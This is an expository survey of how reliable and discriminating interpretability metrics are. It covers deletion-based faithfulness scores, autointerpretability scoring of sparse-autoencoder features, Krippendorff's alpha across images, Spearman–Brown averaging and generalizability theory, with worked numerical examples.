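# Reliability and discriminating power of interpretability metrics

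## What interpretability metrics score, and what is asked of them

Interpretability researchers try to work out why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. A neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which turn a model's behaviour or internal workings into something a person can inspect, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a list of the words that mattered most. Many such methods now exist, and two of them will often explain the same decision differently.

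Looking at explanations does not show which one to believe. If a heatmap for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, a viewer cannot tell whether the method failed or the model really relies on grass, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues point out in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. So researchers use metrics, rules that give a numerical score to an explanation or to a method's explanations on average, and they prefer the method with the better score. That preference is justified only if better methods get better scores.

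### Attributions, features and circuits

An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map. For text, each token (a word or piece of a word) gets a score. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as each input value changes. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a blank reference input to the real one, while LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Some explanations, called rationales, select tokens without scoring them, and the selected tokens are often those an attribution ranks highest.

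Other methods work on the inside of the model. A language model represents each token as a long vector of activations. Each entry in the vector, called a neuron, usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the vector as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with fewer than 60 features active at a time. The SAE that *DECODE* (2026) examines turns 3,584 activations in the open-weight model Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, but the autoencoder doesn't label them, so each feature needs a written description, such as "verbs of going back or returning".

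A circuit is a claim about which parts of a model perform a particular task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation graph. The nodes are typically attention heads (units that move information between tokens) or whole sub-layers, and the edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. One much-studied task is to continue "When Ann and Tom met, Tom handed the book to" with "Ann". A circuit for this task includes only the components that produce the right name.

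### What the scores should capture

A faithfulness metric estimates how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that most uses of explanations require faithfulness. For example, a developer who corrects a model based on an unfaithful explanation may correct the wrong thing. A stability metric measures how much an explanation changes in response to something that should not affect it, such as a barely visible alteration to the image or a new random seed. Agreement metrics compare one explanation with another, which may come from a second method or from people who marked the evidence by hand.

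Explanations that agree with human judgment can be less faithful to the model than ones that don't agree as well. In *ERASER* (2019), DeYoung, Jain and colleagues assembled seven text datasets in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified each label. On movie reviews, ranking words by the model's attention weights matched the human highlights better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a precision–recall measure, with random scores at 0.259). But when the researchers deleted the top-ranked words, the model's confidence fell by 0.187 for LIME's choices and 0.129 for attention's, so the model depended more on the words LIME had picked.

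### Removing the evidence

That deletion test carries the idea behind most faithfulness metrics: take away what the explanation marks as important and watch the output. DeYoung and colleagues made a pair of measures out of it. Write *x* for the input, *r* for the rationale, *x* \ *r* for the input with the rationale deleted, and *m*(·)ⱼ for the probability the model gives to class *j*, the class it predicted for the full input. Then

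$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the evidence ought to hurt. Sufficiency should be low, because the evidence alone ought to be nearly enough. (The name misleads: a lower number means a more sufficient rationale.)

Suppose a sentiment classifier rates "A slow but moving film" as positive with probability 0.90, and two methods each pick one word to explain the rating.

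| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moving" | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "slow" | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

"Moving" scores better on both measures. The negative value for "slow" means that the classifier became more confident when the word was removed, which is hard to reconcile with "slow" being the reason for a positive prediction. For the sentence "A superb and moving film", the probability is 0.96. Removing "moving" lowers it only to 0.93, because "superb" is enough to keep the prediction positive, so comprehensiveness is only 0.03. "Moving" on its own gives 0.80, a sufficiency of 0.16. The word therefore looks irrelevant by comprehensiveness but fairly good by sufficiency, and this sort of redundancy is one reason faithfulness metrics conflict.

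Both formulas need a decision about how many tokens to remove. The deletion curve avoids a single cut-off by removing the input piece by piece, most important first, and recording the output after every step. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, summarised it by the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

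Here *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after *k* removals, *L* is the number of removals, *f* is the model's score for the class, and the angle brackets mean an average over all inputs. In the film example, suppose one method ranks "moving" first, then "film", then "but". The probability goes from 0.90 to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, so the drops are 0, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, and their average is 0.45. A second method puts "film" before "moving". Its probabilities are 0.90, 0.88, 0.30 and 0.25, so its average drop is 0.32. Both methods delete the same three words, so the averages differ only because of the order.

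Samek and colleagues replaced 9-by-9-pixel patches with random pixels, 100 patches per image, in 5,040 images from each of three datasets. DeYoung and colleagues adapted the curve to text by deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses the same five percentages but divides the sum by five, whereas DeYoung and colleagues also count the starting point and divide by six. This difference alone makes the comprehensiveness score of an identical explanation one fifth higher. Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 sources with some version of guided removal, which differ in deletion order, step size, how they measure the drop, and the baseline for comparison.

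A common objection to all of these metrics is that deleting features produces inputs the classifier never trained on, such as "A slow but film". Its confidence may fall because it has lost evidence or because the input is unfamiliar. Some researchers therefore delete the features from the training data as well and retrain. This makes such inputs familiar, but it tests a different model from the one being explained.

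For circuits the operation is much like sufficiency, carried out inside the model. Researchers keep the circuit and replace the activations of every other component with those from an altered prompt whose correct answer is different. Mueller and colleagues score the result as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the margin by which the model favours the right answer over the altered prompt's answer, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. With invented margins of 3.0 for the full model, −1.0 for the empty circuit and 2.2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8.

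The benchmark measures this value at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, so that a method isn't judged by one size. It then reports the area under the resulting curve and the area between the curve and 1. The choice between them matters when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer and so scores above 1. The first area counts the excess in the method's favour, while the second counts it against the method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) kept both measures.

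### From a description to a score

Written descriptions of features need a different kind of test because they don't rank inputs, which leaves no ranking to guide deletion. The usual approach comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to grade them, and covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

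Paulo and colleagues extended the procedure to SAE features. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages that activated the feature, with the active tokens emphasised, and asked it for a description. A scorer model used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The autointerpretability score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

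In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. If the true values on four tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0, a prediction of 0, 0, 3, 0 scores 1 because correlation ignores scale, while a prediction of 0, 3, 0, 0 scores −0.33 because the peak is one token off. In detection, the scorer only judges whether the passage as a whole activates the feature, so placing the peak on the wrong token does not lower the score. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. Researchers commonly report detection and fuzzing scores as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating and on non-activating passages, where chance is 0.5.

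All of these scores measure when a feature is active, not how it affects the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests the two separately. The first test checks whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts its description covers. The second intervenes on the neuron to see whether it carries the concept causally. A description can do well on the first test and poorly on the second.

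### The missing answer key

The obvious way to check any of these metrics would be to see whether it gives high scores to correct explanations. For a trained network nobody has the correct explanation. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call the consequence the Challenge of Unverifiability. They write a score as

$$\hat{q} = \Psi(\Phi, x, f, \hat{y}; \tau)$$

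in which the metric Ψ, with settings τ, takes in the explanation method Φ, the input *x*, the model *f* and its prediction *ŷ*. Only the one number comes out. When it is low, the method may be bad, the metric may be bad, or the model may be one that hardly any method could explain well.

Samek and colleagues tested plain gradient heatmaps for one classifier on two sets of photographs. The heatmaps beat a random ordering of patches, at least over the early deletions, on images from the collection that had supplied the classifier's training data, but did worse than random on images from another collection. The researchers attributed the worse result to gradients being uninformative far from the training data, which is plausible. But they also noted that cluttered scenes contain evidence nearly everywhere, which reduces the differences between orderings, and that AOPC tracked a network's accuracy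 during training. A poor score alone therefore cannot show how much is due to the heatmaps, the images or the network.

One option is to construct a ground truth. Dembinsky and colleagues count 119 sources that do this, but 69 of them rely on human annotations, which record what people find convincing. The other 50 use synthetic data with a planted cause, though the model may have learned to use something else. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known circuit, so that they could check directly whether a method ranks the true edges above the rest. This is about as good as ground truth gets, but we can still only extrapolate from how a metric or method performs on a purpose-built model to how it would perform on an ordinary one.

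Interpretability metrics have accumulated because there is so little to eliminate the weak ones. The VXAI review examined 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed an original metric or a variant. These contained more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers merged into 41 groups. Eighteen groups are intended to measure faithfulness, and three more are partly intended to do so. The reviewers excluded another four as flawed or unrelated to any desirable property of explanations. One of the four rewarded saliency maps for correlating with the input image, so a method could score well by returning the image itself. Another rated word attributions by how useful they were for classifying documents, not by whether they were true. The reviewers identified these problems by reading the definitions. They ran no benchmark, so inclusion in the 41 groups is no evidence that a metric works.

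### Reliability, validity and discriminating power

Reliability is how far a metric gives the same result when something that should not matter changes, such as the sample of inputs or the random seed. Hedström and colleagues point out that anyone can test this without ground truth, by varying those conditions and comparing the scores. Validity is how far the metric measures the property it claims to measure, and in their view nobody can establish that without ground truth. That seems right for direct proof, but a metric that cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from an arbitrary one has failed, even if nobody knows the perfect explanation.

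Discriminating power is how small a difference between methods a metric can detect above its own noise. Even a valid metric can have too little of it for a given comparison. For example, if two methods average 0.60 and 0.62, the gap is within the noise when a fresh sample of inputs typically moves each average by 0.05, but it reflects a real difference in score when the averages typically move by only 0.002.

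A metric can be perfectly repeatable and still useless. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public site for SAE features. The site had cut its activating passages to 17 tokens around the feature's peak, so the ninth token was nearly always marked in them, but it was almost never marked in the non-activating passages. Chen's rule, which answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

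Running this rule again on the same passages gives identical scores, so as a metric of descriptions it has no noise. The scores also stay the same if the description is deleted or replaced with another feature's, so the rule could never show that one explainer writes better descriptions than another. Its score of 0.979 depends on Chen's reconstruction of the mark positions, which the site had not stored. If the marks in the non-activating passages are placed at random, the rule scores 0.880 and is no longer clearly ahead of the language models. A cruder rule that only counts the marks scores 0.969 wherever they fall. There is little sign that the language models used the central mark as a shortcut. In the few passages where it pointed to the wrong answer, 16 per model, they rarely gave that answer.

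## Whether a metric ranks methods the same way from one input to the next

Researchers usually compare explanation methods by averaging each method's score over hundreds or thousands of inputs. The averages don't show whether the top method scored higher on nearly every input or on barely more than half. To find out, researchers rank the methods separately for each input and compare the rankings.

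*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) began this line of work. Its statistics come from psychometrics, the study of how well psychological tests measure people. Psychometrics, like interpretability, has no known correct answers to check its measurements against.

### Images in place of raters

Tomsett and colleagues adapt a check from psychology, in which several raters give the same set of tests to one person and psychologists compare the results. Here the neural network corresponds to the person, each saliency method to a test, and each image to a rater who gives all the tests, and the metric provides the scores. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently the metric ranks the methods from one image to the next. Inter-method reliability is how strongly the methods' scores correlate across images. When it is high, an image on which one method scores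 badly tends to produce bad scores for the others too. Internal-consistency reliability is the correlation between different metrics' scores for the same method's saliency maps.

The researchers left out test–retest reliability, the agreement between two runs of the same test, because their methods and network always give the same output for the same image. But one of their ways to delete a pixel was to give it a random colour, which changes the score from one run to the next. They also called the analogy with psychologists assessing a patient imperfect. Two psychologists who disagree about a patient cannot both be right, but a method may really be better on one image and worse on the next.

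### Krippendorff's alpha

To measure the agreement between images, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the images actually disagree about the methods, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree if chance alone set the ranks. Alpha is 1 when the methods rank in the same order on every image and about 0 when the orders are random. Values below 0 imply systematic disagreement, according to *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI.

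For rankings without ties, both quantities are averages of squared differences between ranks. $D_o$ compares the ranks that two images give to the same method, while $D_e$ compares any two ranks in the whole table. (Krippendorff's more complicated formula for ordinal data gives the same alpha here, because every rank occurs equally often.) Suppose a metric ranks three methods on four images:

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
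|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Four images make six pairs for each method. The squared differences add up to 3 for A, 8 for B and 3 for C, so $D_o$ = 14/18 = 0.778. The whole table contains four 1s, four 2s and four 3s. They form 66 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 96, so $D_e$ = 96/66 = 1.455. Alpha is 1 − 0.778/1.455 = 0.47.

That value is low by the usual standards, even though A comes first on three of four images and C comes last on three. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) gives Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions as 0.667. The threshold comes from content analysis, where people sort texts into categories and a researcher may have to rely on one person's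 judgment of each text.

As the number of images grows, alpha approaches the average rank correlation between the orderings from two different images. The small table has few images, so its average, 0.42, still differs from alpha.

### One network, 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four saliency methods: sensitivity analysis (the size of the gradient), gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP. They also included an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph and ignores the network.

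Two of their metrics were versions of the AOPC deletion curve, with up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels deleted one at a time. One version deletes the most relevant pixels first and the other the least relevant first. The third metric replaces single pixels and correlates each pixel's relevance with the resulting drop in the network's output. A deleted pixel took either the average colour of the dataset or a random colour. These are some of the alphas:

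| Metric | Average colour, four methods | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colour, four methods | Random colour, with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
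| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The highest alpha in the study is 0.48, well below 0.65. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, since with 10,000 images the 99.9 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.50. Deleting more pixels raised the agreement between images. Replacing deleted pixels with random colours lowered agreement when the most relevant pixels were deleted first, perhaps because the colours add noise. It raised agreement when the least relevant pixels were deleted first, and the researchers found the rise at small numbers of pixels hard to explain.

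The order of deletion mattered even more for the average scores. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient × input scored best if the average colour replaced them, and SHAP scored best if random colours did. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best and gradient × input scored worst. Shanklin and colleagues focus on the same kind of conflict, where two faithfulness criteria rank two explanations in opposite orders.

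Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. First, edge-like maps give low relevance to large patches of uniform colour, and painting such a patch in the average colour removes little that the network could use. Second, gradient × input and SHAP give negative relevance to pixels they treat as evidence against the predicted class, and the least-relevant-first order removes those pixels first. The network's confidence was already above 99 per cent on 59 per cent of the images, so removing counter-evidence could hardly raise it. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 0.8 or less, both methods beat a random order. Much of the conflict therefore comes from details of the test, and an edge detector that uses no information about the network can score best under one of them.

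### Why a bad method raises the agreement

Adding the edge detector raised alpha from 0.37 to 0.48 in the best case, although the metric and the images stayed the same. We can see why by adding to the small table a method D that comes last on all four images. The ranks of A, B and C don't change, and D adds no disagreement, so $D_o$ falls to 14/24 = 0.583. The ranks now run from 1 to 4, which raises $D_e$ to 320/120 = 2.667. Alpha therefore rises from 0.47 to 0.78, even though the ranking of A, B and C is no more consistent across images than before.

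Reliability coefficients in general depend on which things are being ranked, because they compare the differences between those things with the noise. For example, in *LogiStory* (2026), a paper on generating illustrated stories, thirty annotators compared eight methods for aesthetic appeal, with an alpha of 0.60. For a subset of four more varied methods, alpha was 0.86. The paper attributes the lower value to methods whose pictures looked alike.

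An alpha therefore depends on both the metric and the set of methods compared. A researcher who wants to know whether a metric can distinguish between four serious candidates should calculate alpha without the edge detector. The edge detector is still useful for checking validity, because a metric that ranks it first has a problem that alpha does not measure.

### Later audits

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, extended the test to 14 methods and eight datasets, from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels to photographs of 224 by 224. They scored 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Most metrics again ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. Agreement was usually highest on the two datasets of 28-by-28 images, but it did not fall steadily as images got larger, and no metric was the most consistent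 on every dataset.

Impact Coverage had the highest alphas on the large photographs. This metric pastes into the image a patch that changes the network's prediction, then measures how well the most relevant pixels cover the patch. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which did best on it, both produce coarse, blocky maps. Such maps may cover a square patch well whether or not every pixel in it matters, so some of the agreement between images could come from a consistent advantage for blocky maps.

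Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise alpha by changing how the network is trained. A network may respond erratically to unfamiliar, partly deleted images, which may make the rankings erratic too, so the researchers added perturbed images to the training and used a loss function that discourages overconfidence. They tested 12 methods with eight metrics on five datasets. In one case alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36, but in another it fell from 0.61 to 0.50. Even when alpha rises, the more consistent ranking is for a network trained this way, and someone with an ordinary network still has to assume that the same methods would rank highest for it.

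Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, avoided deletion altogether. They put four photographs together in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from a target class such as "tabby" and two from other classes. Evidence for "tabby" ought to lie on the cats. Their precision score is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the target photographs: a map with 60 units on the cats and 20 on the cars scores 0.75, and an even spread scores 0.5. For eight methods and two networks, precision had these alphas:

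| Mosaics | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and cats | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Two of these values exceed the customary threshold, so agreement is not inevitably low for saliency metrics. The differences between rows are also consistent with the explanation based on spread. When the network can hardly distinguish the two breeds, every method assigns about equal relevance to both, so all the scores move towards 0.5 and small chance differences determine the ranking.

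A high alpha can mean little, as another of their metrics, sensitivity, shows. Sensitivity is the share of the relevance on the target photographs that is positive. For four methods on ResNet50, its alpha was 0.98 for the mountain dogs, compared with 0.24 for precision. Fresz and colleagues count such higher values as a benefit of their additional metrics. But they also report that one of the four methods, B-cos, gives barely any negative relevance, while Integrated Gradients balances positive and negative. B-cos will therefore have a sensitivity near 1 and Integrated Gradients one near 0.5 on almost any mosaic, wherever the relevance falls. The high alpha largely reflects the mix of positive and negative relevance each method typically gives. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) similarly warns that quantities unrelated to the networks can produce the highest values of Kendall's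 W, a related measure of agreement.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly varied something other than the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, from examples and from theory, that rankings by deletion depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels, which confirms one of the earliest findings. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests whether metrics rank four variants of an SAE the same way when each is retrained from a new random seed. Four reconstruction metrics each gave the same order for all three seeds, which would happen by chance once in 576 times for a given metric. Other metrics in the same benchmark gave no detectable consistent ranking. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanations of models that read documents, reports only each method's mean rank over all tasks, datasets and models, which doesn't show whether the ranking changes from one input to the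 next.

These checks are still not routine. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reviewed eleven surveys and found that few metrics are introduced with any analysis of sensitivity or stability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still takes its evidence from Tomsett and colleagues, and says that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. That evidence covers only one network and four methods, which is too little to support "often". Tomsett and colleagues presented their results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, and advised readers to repeat the checks on their own models and data.

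### Whether the disagreement is error

A low alpha counts against a metric only if the methods have one correct order for every image, and they may not. Integrated Gradients might suit photographs with a dark background and LIME those with one large object, in which case a perfect metric would rank them differently from image to image. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper, similarly argues that unstable rankings reflect differences in what the methods compute "rather than mere measurement noise". But the benchmarks it cites show the order changing between architectures, datasets and metrics, and don't show whether it also changes between images from one dataset.

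Fresz and colleagues give more direct evidence for the objection. On the cars-and-cats mosaics, most correlations between different methods' precision scores were close to zero, and the highest was 0.54. Mosaics that were hard for one method were not especially hard for the others. Their metric deletes nothing and draws no random colours, so noise from those steps cannot explain the low correlations. Tomsett and colleagues also found that scores depended on the class of the image. Frogs, for example, got better results than other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

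Noise in the metric can also make rankings differ between images. Gevaert and colleagues measured this noise for Sensitivity-n, a metric that deletes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the total relevance of the deleted pixels. They scored the same explanation 100 times on each of 256 images. On large photographs, where 100 random sets are a tiny fraction of those possible, repeated scores varied a great deal relative to the differences between images. When they deleted whole segments of the image instead of single pixels, the noise shrank and alpha rose, meaning that the images agreed more on the ranking. This suggests that some of the disagreement between images came from noise rather than from real differences between methods.

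The objection is right that alpha cannot identify the cause of a low value. The cause may be real differences between images, noise in the scoring, or methods too similar to separate. Telling these apart requires repeated measurements and dividing the variance into its sources. Whatever the cause, a low alpha means the ranking on past images is a poor guide to which method will score best on the next one.

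### Why the average can still be reliable

Suppose a metric compares only two methods, A and B, and A beats B on 60 per cent of images. Two images chosen at random agree about the winner with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and disagree with probability 0.48. Agreement counts as a rank correlation of +1 and disagreement as −1, so alpha is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, which means the ranking is nearly random from image to image. Yet B would win more often than A in only about 2 per cent of samples of 100 images, and in a sample of 10,000, A's share of wins would almost always lie between 59 and 61 per cent.

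The Spearman–Brown formula describes this effect for any number of methods. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *n* raters is

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

This is roughly the correlation to expect between the average ranking from one set of *n* images and the average ranking from another set of the same size. Since alpha is practically the correlation between two single images, it can stand in for ρ. Three of the alphas that Tomsett and colleagues found without the edge detector give:

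| Alpha | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

Even the worst metric in their study should therefore give nearly the same average ranking on a fresh set of 10,000 images. Their plots support this, since the confidence intervals around the AOPC averages were so narrow that they were barely visible, even though scores varied widely between images. The paper concludes that average scores are an unreliable guide to how the methods will do on future test images, but this is true only for individual images, not for the average over several thousand.

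The same arithmetic casts doubt on fixed cut-offs. In a worked example, Gevaert and colleagues ran a pilot study on 64 images and discarded every metric with an alpha below 0.3. A metric with an alpha of 0.1 would fail, even though its average ranking over the 256 images in their main study would have a reliability of 0.97. The rule makes sense as a way to save computing time, since consistent metrics need fewer images, but it doesn't identify which averages are trustworthy.

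Averaging helps much less when there are few raters. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people rated explanations. The intraclass correlation (the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between the explanations) was 0.046 for one rater and 0.301 for the average of all nine, about what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, it would take about 400 such raters to reach 0.95.

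Published reliabilities are easy to misread if it isn't clear whether they describe a single reviewer or the average of a panel. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* reports alphas between 0.43 and 0.47 for expert reviewers of AI-written analyses, but intraclass correlations of up to 0.94. The paper attributes the gap to some reviewers being consistently strict or lenient, which lowers alpha but doesn't affect that version of the intraclass correlation. But the 0.94 also describes the average of the whole panel, while alpha describes a single reviewer, so some gap would remain even if all the reviewers were equally strict.

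### What a reliable average leaves open

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from image to image. If every deleted pixel is replaced with the average colour, any advantage this gives one method is present in all 10,000 images and remains in the average. This is how gradient × input could rank first with one colour scheme and SHAP with the other, even though both rankings used the whole test set. Changing the network or dataset can also change the ranking. In the comparison by Fresz and colleagues, LIME had the best mean precision on the ImageNet mosaics for ResNet50 but the fifth best for VGG11.

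An average score and a count of wins can favor different methods. If A beats B by 0.01 on 60 images and loses by 0.10 on the other 40, A wins on most images but its average score is 0.034 lower. The Spearman–Brown figures above apply to average ranks, whereas most benchmarks report average scores, so a benchmark ought to report both.

Even a reliable average is weak evidence about a single explanation. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs less computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80 per cent of the images by most metrics. Someone who relies on that result to choose DeepSHAP for a single photograph will therefore get the lower-scoring map 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Testing more images would estimate that percentage more precisely but would not reduce the risk. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on most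 images.

The alternative, scoring both maps on the photograph in question and keeping the better one, works only if the score of a single explanation is repeatable, and sometimes it isn't. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives an example from autointerpretability, chosen to illustrate the problem. The researchers drew five samples of text from the same corpus and had a language model describe one SAE feature of the small model Pythia-160M each time. All five descriptions were nearly identical and concerned algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so a single draw could have made the same description look worthless or rather good.

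The remedy here is to repeat the measurement on the same input, with new passages, random colours or sets of deleted pixels, and average the scores. The Spearman–Brown formula still applies, but *n* is now the number of repetitions for one explanation, so the thousands of other inputs in a benchmark do not increase it.

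## Splitting the variation in scores into its sources

To decide which parts of an evaluation to repeat, a researcher has to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Averaging over more photographs, for example, does not remove an advantage that one method gets from the colour used to replace pixels. The usual tool for making these estimates is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed in the 1960s for educational and psychological tests.

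### A model of one score

Suppose a researcher scores several explanation methods on the same inputs, and repeats the scoring with several perturbations, meaning ways to replace whatever the test deletes. The score of method *m* on input *i* with perturbation *p* is

$$X_{mip} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_p + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mp} + \nu_{ip} + \varepsilon_{mip}$$

Here μ is the overall average. The method term $\nu_m$ is how far the method generally scores above or below that average, which is what the researcher wants to know. The terms $\nu_i$ and $\nu_p$ are how much an input or a perturbation shifts the scores of all methods alike, and $\nu_{ip}$ is the same for a particular combination of the two.

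Two of the interactions can change the ranking of methods. The method-by-input term $\nu_{mi}$ is a method's extra advantage on one input, as when LIME does especially well on photographs with one large object. The method-by-perturbation term $\nu_{mp}$ is its extra advantage under one perturbation. *Back to the Baseline* is about this second interaction. The residual ε contains the three-way interaction and pure noise, which a researcher can separate only by scoring the same explanation more than once under identical conditions.

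This is a random-effects model, which treats every term except μ as a random draw from a distribution with mean zero and its own variance. That suits inputs, because the 100 photographs in a benchmark represent all the photographs that could have been in it. If the terms are independent, the variance of a single score is the sum of their variances, which are called variance components. In the theory's terms, the methods are the object of measurement, and inputs and perturbations are facets.

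### Estimating the components

The spread of the methods' averages overstates the method component, because equally good methods would still get slightly different averages on a finite set of inputs. The estimate therefore has to subtract the spread that noise alone would produce. Take three methods and four inputs, with one perturbation:

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean |
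|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. The method means deviate from the overall mean of 0.5 by 0.2, 0 and −0.2. Each method has four inputs, so each squared deviation counts four times and the sum is 0.32. Dividing by two degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 0.16. Subtracting the overall mean and the method and input effects from every cell leaves four nonzero residuals, each 0.1 in size. Their squares add up to 0.04, and dividing by six degrees of freedom gives a residual mean square of 0.0067.

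On average, the method mean square equals four times the method component plus the residual variance. The method component is therefore (0.16 − 0.0067)/4 = 0.038. The same steps give 0.011 for inputs. Smith, Kline and Kline (2024), in *GeneralizIT*, give the general rule, which for two facets is

$$\sigma^2_m = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mi} - MS_{mp} + MS_{mip}}{n_i\, n_p}$$

These subtractions can produce a negative number, although a variance cannot be negative. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, follows the usual practice of replacing negative estimates with zero. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, does the same but warns that a negative estimate means the design cannot separate the source from noise, not that the source contributes nothing. Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases the estimates upward when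 the true component is zero, because they are then sometimes too high but never too low.

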